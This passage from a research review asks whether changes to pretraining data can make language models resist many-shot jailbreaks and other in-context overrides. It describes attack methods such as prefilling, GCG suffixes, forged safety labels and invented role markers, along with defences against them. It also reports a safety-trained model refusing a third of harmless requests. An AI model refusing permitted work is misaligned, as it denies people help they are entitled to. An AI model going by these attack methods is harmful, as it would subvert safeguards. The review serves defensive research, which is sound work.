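The rewritten documents kept the facts but explained the dangers. For the worst material, the team wrote conversations in which one speaker declines another's harmful request. They also marked unsafe passages with a warning tag during pretraining, and used a search method during generation to discard the continuations most likely to lead to the tag. This lowered the rate to about 8 percent.

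Maini and colleagues think the model trained only on safe text did worse because it had never learned to recognise and respond to harmful material. This would fit the biography experiment, in which a model learned to resist false context only after seeing documents that contradicted themselves. Before the mathematics training, all the safety-trained models refused nearly every harmful request. Single-prompt tests therefore missed a large difference that appeared only after that training, and they could also miss a difference in many-shot curves.

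Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, repeated this kind of training but varied when they introduced the rewritten and refusing material. With ordinary sampling, the safest base models read only safe text for the first 20 or 60 percent of pretraining and the rewritten and refusing material after that. Using only safe text throughout again produced the least safe base model. With the tag-based search, introducing the material from the beginning worked best, so no single schedule was best under both methods.

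Filtering also fails if a model can work out the harmful content for itself. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a tiny model and an invented set of drugs. Statements such as "drug B leads to heart failure" counted as safe, because a patient may need to know about side effects. Statements that named a drug in answer to "what causes heart failure?" counted as harmful. Even with every harmful statement removed from the training data, attacks that supplied the first word of the model's reply got a harmful answer 30.6 percent of the time. Removing all mention of dangerous outcomes nearly eliminated these harmful answers, but it also cut accuracy on legitimate questions from 73 to 54 percent.

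### Putting judgements inside the documents

Li and colleagues propose adding safety checks to the text instead. They split each pretraining document into segments of up to about 100 words and placed a verdict after each one, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category. An unsafe verdict comes with an end-of-text signal, so the model learns to stop. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and could add the verdicts during pretraining, post-training or both.

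The result was tested with two kinds of attack. A prefilling attack writes the opening characters of a harmful reply and makes the model continue from there. GCG searches for a string of characters that, when added to the request, makes the model comply. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that produced unsafe replies.

| Verdicts added in | Prefilling | GCG, DirectHarm4 requests | GCG, AdvBench requests |
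|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.2 | 21.2 | 35.7 |
| Pretraining only | 65.5 | 22.4 | 60.2 |
| Post-training only | 17.7 | 4.9 | 7.4 |
| Both | 7.5 | 2.9 | 1.6 |

Including verdicts in the pretraining data did not help on its own, because ordinary post-training taught the model a format without verdicts. Post-training provided most of the protection, and the pretraining data then prevented about 40 to 80 percent of the attacks that would have succeeded with post-training alone.

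Of the attacks in these studies, prefilling is probably the most like a many-shot prompt, because in both the model has to depart from harmful text attributed to it. The verdicts might also help against longer prompts. Each verdict is about the segment just before it, so a hundred earlier harmful replies might have little influence on the next one. But an attacker could label every one of those replies "Safe" and let the model copy the labels. In the invented drug world, harmful answers stayed at or below 7.6 percent when the team put one forged safe label at the start of a reply, but they didn't test hundreds of forged labels.

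In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added reflections by the Assistant to the pretraining data. They chose about 10 percent of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus, with half of the chosen text harmful and half benign. At a random point in each document, they inserted a special marker followed by a short first-person reflection on the text so far. The same marker later introduces the Assistant's replies in conversation. The reflections were based on a written constitution and made up only 0.55 percent of the training tokens.

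In models with 3 billion parameters, including reflections throughout pretraining reduced misaligned choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas by about 18 percentage points compared with ordinary pretraining. Including them only in the final stage did not reduce these choices, but it was enough to improve resistance to jailbreaks. The advantage of starting early was much smaller in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on less text. This could mean the method works better at larger scale, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

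This disagrees with Tice and colleagues' finding that documents added late in training work nearly as well. Their documents described almost the same dilemmas as their test, whereas the constitution never mentions the dilemmas Minder and colleagues used. A model may need early and varied exposure to learn broad values, but it can learn the expected answer to a familiar type of question quite late.

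The reflections are also the closest published match to the protected cue, a marker after which good behaviour doesn't depend on what came before. The text before the marker is harmful about half the time, but a principled reflection always follows it, so a model could learn that harmful text is poor evidence about what the Assistant will do next. That would slow the model's update toward harmful behaviour in context, as well as lower its prior on that behaviour.

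This hope has two problems. First, the harmful text before the marker is almost always written by someone else, so the model gets almost no practice at recovering from the Assistant's own misconduct. Second, jailbreak resistance depends on the marker's exact wording. When the researchers replaced the marker with the plain word "assistant" at test time, resistance collapsed in every model, though choices in the dilemmas barely changed. The benefit in the dilemmas appeared only when post-training used replies in the same style as the reflections.

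### Do models revert to what pretraining taught them?

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that trained models are elastic, meaning that they tend to keep the distribution they learned in pretraining and return to it quickly if further fine-tuning disturbs their alignment. If so, values in pretraining data should last longer than values added in post-training.

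Their theory treats a language model as a program that compresses its training data, since predicting text well and compressing it well are mathematically equivalent. A model with limited capacity saves the most space by favouring its largest dataset. When a small new dataset disturbs the model, the theory predicts approximately:

|D₁| · Δ₁ = |D₂| · Δ₂

Here |D₁| and |D₂| are the sizes of the pretraining and alignment datasets, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are how far the model's predictions move away from each. The researchers compare this to two springs in series, in which the stiffer one stretches less. Olmo 3 was trained on about 6 trillion tokens before post-training and 45 billion during it, so by this formula a disturbance would move the model about 130 times further from its post-training data than from its pretraining data.

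The formula ignores the order of training and treats every token alike. This matters because in the charter experiment, 164 examples outweighed 190 million tokens. The theory might still hold if the charter documents count as a small dataset next to the rest of pretraining, but then adding documents about values to the pretraining data would do little to protect those values from being overridden.

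The evidence from later fine-tuning is mixed as well. In the mathematics test, the standard model's rate of harmful compliance nearly quadrupled, while the safety-pretrained model's rate changed only slightly. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, confirmed that this model, SafeLM, keeps its safety better under fine-tuning, but found that it scored much lower on general knowledge and reasoning than a comparable standard model. Some of SafeLM's safety may just be a readiness to refuse, since Minder and colleagues found that it refused 33 percent of harmless requests.

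Minder and colleagues got a less encouraging result with their own models. After further training on chemistry, the success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent, and training on reflections from the start of pretraining gave no clear protection. Mixing in 5 percent safety examples restored refusals. The results may differ because SafeLM was trained on conversations full of explicit refusals, while these models were trained on reflections. The advantage in moral dilemmas still persisted after the chemistry training.

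Shang and colleagues also showed that a model can acquire this durability after pretraining. They had a standard model write replies to safety prompts and trained it to match SafeLM's predictions at each token. Later fine-tuning raised this model's rate of harmful compliance by 5.0 percentage points, compared with 11.6 points for a model given ordinary safety training. The model also kept most of its general ability. What a model learns may therefore matter more for durable safety than whether it learns it during pretraining.

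Resisting fine-tuning is different from resisting a prompt, however, because fine-tuning changes the weights and a prompt doesn't. A prompt full of harmful replies steers the model towards a particular kind of character, rather than just disrupting its behaviour and letting it return to its most common pretrained behaviour. Elasticity could help if the model did return to that behaviour, because better pretraining data would improve it.

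### The missing measurement

These studies mainly tested models with single prompts or further fine-tuning. The table lists the part of each study that came closest to testing a long or misleading context.

| Study | Main tests of behaviour | Closest to an in-context override |
|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Two-choice questions | None |
| OpenAI | Questions, chats and agentic tasks | Final replies in real conversations, and agentic tasks |
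| Baines and colleagues | Single assignments of crews | Conflicting examples in fine-tuning |
| Maini and colleagues | Harmful requests | None |
| Sam and colleagues | Harmful requests | Optimised strings added to requests |
| Li and colleagues | Harmful requests | The first 20 characters of a harmful reply |
| Minder and colleagues | Dilemmas and eight sets of jailbreaks | An attacker model that keeps refining its request |
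| Shang and colleagues | Harmful requests | None |

None of these tests varied the number of harmful examples in a prompt or tracked a value turn by turn through a long conversation, so they can't give a shot exponent or a rate of persona drift. Ji and colleagues studied changes to the weights, so their theory doesn't give either figure.

A model that scores better on single prompts could still be overridden with only a few more in-context examples. Suppose that the fall from 34 to 9 percent in the post-trained models of Tice and colleagues came entirely from lower prior odds of a misaligned character. Those odds would have fallen by a factor of roughly 5. If each harmful example multiplies the odds by 1.5, an attacker could make up the difference with four more examples.

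Tice and colleagues have released models that could be used to check this. The models differ mainly in the text about AI in their pretraining data, and their 16,384-token context window fits about 50 examples of 300 tokens, or far more of the short two-choice questions. Researchers could plot each model's misaligned choices against the number of misaligned examples in the prompt. Curves with the same exponent but different intercepts would mean that the documents about AI had only lowered the prior. A smaller exponent in the model trained on documents about aligned AI would be the first direct evidence that pretraining data can slow the override.

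## What useful adaptation would be lost, and can the resistance be made selective?

A model that gave less weight to everything in its prompt would be harder to override, but it would also be worse at learning new tasks, reading documents and accepting corrections. Small experiments show that training can make a model discount some kinds of text more than others. But the best result so far against many-shot attacks came from fine-tuning a finished model, not from changing its pretraining data.

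### What depends on learning from context

Someone with a few hundred labelled examples of a task can put them in a prompt instead of training a model on them. In 2024, when long context windows were new, several teams measured how much this helps. Kim and colleagues, in their study of many-shot attacks, note that Agarwal and colleagues saw consistent improvement using prompts of up to a million tokens. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) found that performance kept rising with thousands of examples on many datasets with many possible labels. Fine-tuning needed more data but could outperform prompting once it had enough. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) reports that having enough examples to fill the window mattered more than choosing them carefully. When there were too few real examples to fill it,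 adding artificial ones improved results by 5 percent.

How much a model gains from more in-context examples depends on the task. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (Zou, Khalifa and Wang, 2024) separates tasks where a model only has to find the most similar examples from tasks where it has to understand all of them together. The best models did well on the first kind with up to 64,000 tokens of context, but many models got much worse on the second kind at only 16,000.

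This difference might let developers make the resistance selective. Many-shot attacks can work with examples from other categories of harm, so they don't seem to depend on finding a similar example. A developer might be able to weaken the combined effect of hundreds of examples without weakening lookup. Nobody has tried this. Harmful and harmless tasks follow the same power law, which is a reason to doubt that the combined effect can be cleanly separated from lookup.

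Reading documents matters at least as much as learning from examples. *CL-bench* (2026) describes a benchmark of 1,899 tasks that require knowledge a model can't have learned in pretraining, such as unfamiliar rules or procedures. According to *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026), the benchmark's documents average about 10,400 tokens, and the longest have 65,000. GPT-5.1, the best model in the original tests, solved 23.7 percent of the tasks. Newer models may well do better, but success on such tasks depends almost entirely on using the context, so a general resistance to context would put a model's whole score at risk.

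Prompts also give models facts newer than their training data. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests a harder case, in which the prompt contradicts what the model learned. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 200 to 500 documents per fact, each with its fact in a marked block at the start. The model then believed facts in such a block more firmly than an ordinary model believed facts in its prompt, but it gave way when a user argued with it. Models each trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact held it more firmly than this model did. Models already believe facts in the prompt less firmly than facts trained into their weights, and discounting the prompt would widen that gap.

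The evidence that assigned roles improve accuracy is weak. *Can Role Vectors Affect LLM Behaviour?* (Potertì, Seveso and Mercorio) describes the direct effect of personas on performance as uncertain. Roles matter more for the products developers build on them than for accuracy. An agent called Paul lost its identity as soon as a software fault removed its system prompt. A model more strongly attached to its trained character might not have adopted that identity at all.

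### Would values that are harder to override also be harder to correct?

Training can give a model the wrong values, or the right values with a mistaken idea of what they require. A developer who notices can add a line to the system prompt the same day and retrain the model later. A user can explain that a refusal is based on a misunderstanding. If pretraining makes trained values resist the prompt, the developer's added line and the user's explanation both become less effective.

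Berczi and colleagues measured something close to this in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on harmless biographical facts about Hitler until it took on his persona. They then filled the prompt with typical assistant answers, such as "As an AI, I don't have a birthplace". The table shows how much of the lost alignment score these answers restored.

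| Passes through the fine-tuning data | Identified as Hitler before correction | Alignment loss that the prompt reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 68% |
| 5 | 99% | 14% |

More training made the persona harder to correct from the prompt. With only four or eight corrective answers, the less heavily trained models identified as Hitler more often than before, apparently because the question-and-answer format resembled their fine-tuning data. The result comes from one model with one persona, but it fits the Bayesian account, which predicts that strong prior odds make a character harder to change with evidence in the prompt, whether that character is good or bad.

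The usual reply is that developers can correct a model by retraining it, so they don't need to do it through the prompt. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, by the research group Forethought, partly supports this. Forethought expects narrow, easily noticed behaviours to be fairly easy to change from one model to the next, because a developer can write training data to counter them. It thinks abstract attitudes and goals could be much harder to change quickly. If so, a mistaken idea of honesty would be a much larger problem than a mistaken rule about medical questions.

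Forethought suggests that developers prepare for such mistakes by writing alternative specifications of a model's behaviour, along with the fine-tuning data, reinforcement learning tasks and tests needed to switch to them. It also suggests favouring values that would be good in a wide range of futures, such as honesty and impartiality, though it admits that the list is short. It does not treat easy correction as always good, because a model that accepts every correction would also accept one from someone trying to seize power.

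Earlier experiments support the claim that retraining works. In the charter experiment, 164 fine-tuning examples were enough to change which motive a model followed. But if developers can easily retrain a value, later training can also easily erase it. This is tolerable for a closed model, because only the developer can change the weights, and it makes sense to want values that resist prompts but can be changed by training. Anyone can retrain an open model, so its developer has to choose between values that are easy to retrain and values that are hard to erase.

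Retraining also doesn't help users, who can adapt the model only through the prompt. They would need a model that resists a prompt full of misconduct but still responds to a relevant explanation.

### Selecting by content

A developer could make good conduct common and consistent in the pretraining data while leaving names, formats and unusual definitions rare and varied. The model might then use its weights for conduct and its context for the rest, as some of the small models used weights for common items and context for rare ones.

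The resistance would be selective if the shot exponent fell for harmful behaviour but stayed the same for harmless tasks. No experiment on language models has produced this result by changing how often content appears in the pretraining data.

Unlike a birth date, good conduct depends partly on context. A model may need to refuse one person's question about a lethal dose but answer the same question carefully for a nurse. A novelist may want cruel dialogue, and a security team may want an example of a phishing email. If the training data showed assistants behaving identically whatever came before, a model might learn to ignore the details that make a request acceptable. The documents would have to vary those details and show the assistant responding to them, while also showing that earlier misconduct by an assistant doesn't change how it behaves. A developer couldn't achieve this by adjusting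 word frequencies, because it depends on what the documents mean.

Training on contradictory documents made a model rely more on its weights, but also made it use context about strangers less. Later training might restore some of that use of context. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) describes altering real documents so that a model can't answer questions about them from memory, then training it on reasoning that relies on the altered text. On 836 CL-bench tasks based on public documents, accuracy rose from 9.0 percent to 12.2 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 14.1 percent after reinforcement learning. The method wasn't meant to change how models resolve conflicts between context and weights, and the paper doesn't report whether the training made values easier to override.

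### Selecting by training method

*Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori et al., 2024) presents a way to strengthen the division between common and rare words without changing the data. Most readers of English can tell from "the gluck is wug" that "gluck" is a noun and "wug" an adjective, even though they have never seen either word. The paper starts from this ability, which it calls structural in-context learning because the model has to rely on the structure of the sentence.

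To test whether a model could infer a word's part of speech from context, they replaced the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it on entering the model, with random numbers. They checked whether the model's internal activations still showed the right part of speech. In small language models called MultiBERTs, this ability appeared early in training and then fell to chance. The models also became more likely to go by the word itself when it appeared in the wrong place, as in "The happy is dog".

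Anand and colleagues tried to preserve the ability in small transformers trained on a vocabulary of 10,000 invented nouns and adjectives. They compared three versions of a technique called weight forgetting. Active forgetting comes from earlier research on adding languages to a model, and Anand and colleagues devised the other two:

1. In active forgetting, they replaced all the embeddings with new random numbers at regular intervals, usually every 1,000 steps, and kept the rest of the weights. The model could no longer count on having memorised a word, so it had to use the sentence. Accuracy on unseen words became nearly perfect, but the model stopped relying on memory even for common words.
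2. In temporary forgetting, they did this only for the first part of training and then let the embeddings develop normally. The model kept its ability to use the sentence and went on to memorise the common words.
3. In probabilistic temporary forgetting, they worked on a model that had already finished pretraining. At each fine-tuning step, they gave about 10 percent of the tokens random embeddings, updated the weights, and restored the original embeddings.

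Temporary forgetting produced the intended division. When a sentence contradicted a word's usual part of speech, the model relied on memory for common words and on the sentence for rare ones. The length of the forgetting period gave rough control over how strongly the model preferred memory for common words. The method worked for word distributions with a Zipf exponent of 1 or more. L2 regularisation, which had stopped the decline of ordinary in-context learning in Singh and colleagues' experiments, did not preserve structural in-context learning.

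The third version also helped GPT-2 large, a real but old language model. After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, the model was much better at completing simple logical arguments that contained unseen words and performed about the same on arguments with familiar words.

For the pretraining proposal, weight forgetting is more useful for limiting the loss of useful adaptation than for creating resistance. It could help a model keep handling new names and terms while training strengthens its memory of other things. But it resets only the embeddings, which store information about individual tokens. A disposition to refuse dangerous requests is presumably spread over many other layers. Resetting those layers would be a different experiment and would risk erasing much more of what the model has learned.

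The method also has practical problems. Performance dropped after each reset, and more sharply when the word distribution was highly skewed. Anand and colleagues had to search for good settings, which takes little compute for a toy model but a lot for a model trained on trillions of tokens. They leave open whether the method works in large-scale pretraining.

### Selecting by source

Many-shot jailbreaking depends on the model treating text written by a user as evidence about how the Assistant behaves. A person who reads a letter forged in their name doesn't conclude that they wrote it. If a model could track who wrote each part of its prompt, it could learn a task from a user's examples without taking them as a record of its own behaviour.

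Ordinary pretraining gives models little practice at judging sources. *The SMeL Test* (2025) notes that models read documents from many sources without labels, so they have to tell sources apart mainly by style. When sources are labelled, models can learn which is more reliable. In *Taken out of context* (2023), researchers fine-tuned models on conflicting descriptions of invented chatbots from two invented publications, TechNews and BusinessNews. Unlabelled examples in the same data agreed with one publication more often than with the other. In every condition, the models learned to give the more reliable publication's answer.

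Developers can easily add such labels to pretraining data. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting each document's web address before its text for the first 90 percent of training and leaving it out for the rest. Adding a suitable address to a prompt could then steer the finished model. Scrambled addresses also worked, which suggests that the labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source.

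A many-shot prompt mixes speakers within one text, so labels for whole documents aren't enough. In *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested labels for single tokens. They replaced about 10 percent of the training tokens with plausible but wrong words, then tried two remedies that relied on knowing exactly where the wrong words were.

The first remedy was to stop training the model to predict the wrong words. This undid none of the damage to the model's predictions on clean text, and GPT-2 got slightly worse. The second was to keep training on every word but add a learned vector, or flag, to the input at each wrong word. This undid 39 percent of the damage in GPT-2 and 41 percent in SmolLM2, another small model.

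The difference arises because the model learns both to predict each token and to use it to predict what follows. Removing a token as a prediction target still leaves it as context, where a plausible wrong word does more harm than a random one. The flag lets the model learn how far to rely on the token as context. This is direct evidence that pretraining can teach a model to discount marked text, although Yuan and colleagues measured prediction error, not behaviour. A developer would also need a classifier to decide which pretraining text to mark, but in a live conversation the software already records which words came from the user.

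Chat models do get markers of this kind, since special tokens show where each message begins and whose it is. But Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that current models still judge who is speaking partly by style and formatting. *The Illusion of Role Separation* reports that fine-tuned models identified roles by the type of task and by how close the text was to the start of the prompt. Changing the numbers that encode each token's position helped the models learn clearer boundaries between roles.

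Role embeddings make the marking harder to miss by repeating it at every token. Panickssery and Ackerman tested the idea, which they credit to Cem Anil, in *Role embeddings making authorship more salient to LLMs* (2025). In the stronger version, they changed the activation h of every assistant token at nearly every layer of a Llama 3 model:

h ← h − (h·a)a − (h·u)u + 0.5‖h‖a

Here a and u are unit vectors that stand for "assistant" and "user". The two subtractions remove whatever the activation already contained in those directions, and the last term adds a fixed amount of the correct vector, which is a for assistant tokens and u for user tokens. A user's text therefore carries the user vector even if it reads like the Assistant's.

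Panickssery and Ackerman fine-tuned the model with role vectors on about 2,000 examples, including many-shot attacks that ended in a proper reply. This flattened the many-shot power law more than the same fine-tuning without the vectors. A weaker version that changed only the input embeddings helped less. But the stronger version also flattened the curve on a harmless task of continuing number sequences, so the model had become worse at learning from a user's examples in general. Panickssery and Ackerman suspect that they introduced the vectors too late in training, and suggest using them from the start of instruction tuning.

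It's less clear that they should go into pretraining. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct* (2025), by the same researchers, found that the chat version of Llama 3 8B could reliably tell its own writing from human writing, while the base version couldn't. They think the chat model was probably drawing on its experience with its own outputs. If so, a model lacks part of what it needs to tell its own writing from someone else's until post-training. Pretraining documents could still teach the more general lesson that one speaker's conduct is poor evidence about another's.

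Berczi and colleagues showed that a prompt alone can also teach a model what a new marker means. They mixed tagged facts about Hitler with untagged answers from an ordinary assistant, and the model took on Hitler's persona for tagged questions but mostly not for untagged ones. When they swapped the tags, the effect reversed. An attacker who can't type the real role markers may therefore be able to define substitutes.

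### The cheaper rival

Ackerman and Panickssery later got better results against many-shot attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by combining two simple measures instead of using role vectors. Input cleaning removes the model's real role markers from user input, so the attacker has to invent others. Fine-tuning then trains the model to recover at the end of an attack.

The training set had about 4,000 examples. Each attack in it contained 8 to 65 shots in which an assistant insulted the user or answered harmful questions, followed by a polite reply or a refusal. Half the attacks used real role markers and half used invented ones. Ackerman and Panickssery trained the model only on the final reply, and mixed in ordinary conversations and number sequences to protect its other abilities.

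The table shows the percentage of replies to the longest attacks tested that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate. These attacks had 48 shots, except those using the third set of harmful requests, which had 28. The second and third sets were not used in training.

| Attack | Original model | With input cleaning | With fine-tuning | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 56 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
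| Harmful requests, set 2 | 71 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 79 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Insults | 4 | 27 | 100 | 99 |

Fine-tuning also changed the slope of the many-shot curve, which Anil and colleagues had been unable to do. On three of the four sets, adding examples no longer made the bad reply more likely. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this to including attacks with invented markers in the training data, because without them the model didn't generalise beyond what it had seen. They also suspect that cleaning worked so well partly because a model this small has trouble understanding unfamiliar markers. A larger model might understand them.

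The fine-tuned model did fairly well on the harmless tests. It matched the original on a task it could learn only from examples, labeling each digit in a string of ones and zeros as even or odd. It refused fewer harmless requests than the original and scored about the same on a test of general conversation (7.73 out of 10, against the original's 7.85). However, it had lost some of its explanatory style, and when judges compared ordinary replies side by side, they preferred the original model's 52 to 59 percent of the time and the fine-tuned model's only 18 to 23 percent.

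One small labelling task is weak evidence that useful adaptation survived. The digits don't conflict with anything the model was trained to do, so the results don't show whether the model became less willing to accept a redefined word or an unusual character. Nobody tested, for example, whether a comedian who supplies 50 examples of friendly insults and asks for another would now get a polite reply.

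The attacks were also short. On the first set of harmful requests, the fine-tuned model's resistance still weakened as shots were added, and Ackerman and Panickssery projected that it would start to fail at around 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. They considered this safe because they gave the model's context window as 8,192 tokens. But Kim and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so a 32,000-token attack would fit easily. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that training on longer attacks might raise the limit, but they didn't try it.

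### What would a change to pretraining add?

Fine-tuning is far cheaper to test than changes to pretraining data. One run of the role-embedding experiment took about 15 minutes on a rented processor and cost around 40 cents. Minder and colleagues had another model write reflections for 51.4 million documents, which came to about 2.7 billion tokens, before they could start pretraining. Each version of the data then needed its own training run. A developer can try hundreds of fine-tuning recipes for the price of one such comparison, and can fix a mistake without starting again.

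Defences added late in training also have an advantage, because less training follows that could undo them, at least until someone fine-tunes an open model. A model may take all of pretraining to develop a preference for its weights over the context, and instruction tuning can then reverse it. The studies that Baines and colleagues review disagree about how well the effects of midtraining documents survive.

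Even within pretraining, starting early may not help with this problem. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, models that read the reflections only in the final stage of pretraining resisted jailbreaks better than models that read them throughout. The researchers suggest that recent exposure strengthens the refusals that post-training teaches. Starting early did matter for the moral dilemmas.

The best argument for acting during pretraining is that it covers a much wider range of speakers and situations than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning against attacks tends to cover only the forms that the developer thought of. Ackerman and Panickssery needed invented markers in the training data before the defence generalised, and *The Illusion of Role Separation* describes adding more varied data as patching one shortcut after another. A habit learned in pretraining might hold against forms of attack that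 no fine-tuning set includes. Minder and colleagues make a similar argument for values in general, but their own jailbreak results don't support it.

To be worthwhile, a pretraining change would have to improve on a model that already had input cleaning and fine-tuning against many-shot attacks. Comparing it with an undefended model would overstate its benefit. The most informative tests would use prompts much longer than those in the fine-tuning data and include kinds of misconduct missing from that data, since these simpler defences are most likely to fail there.
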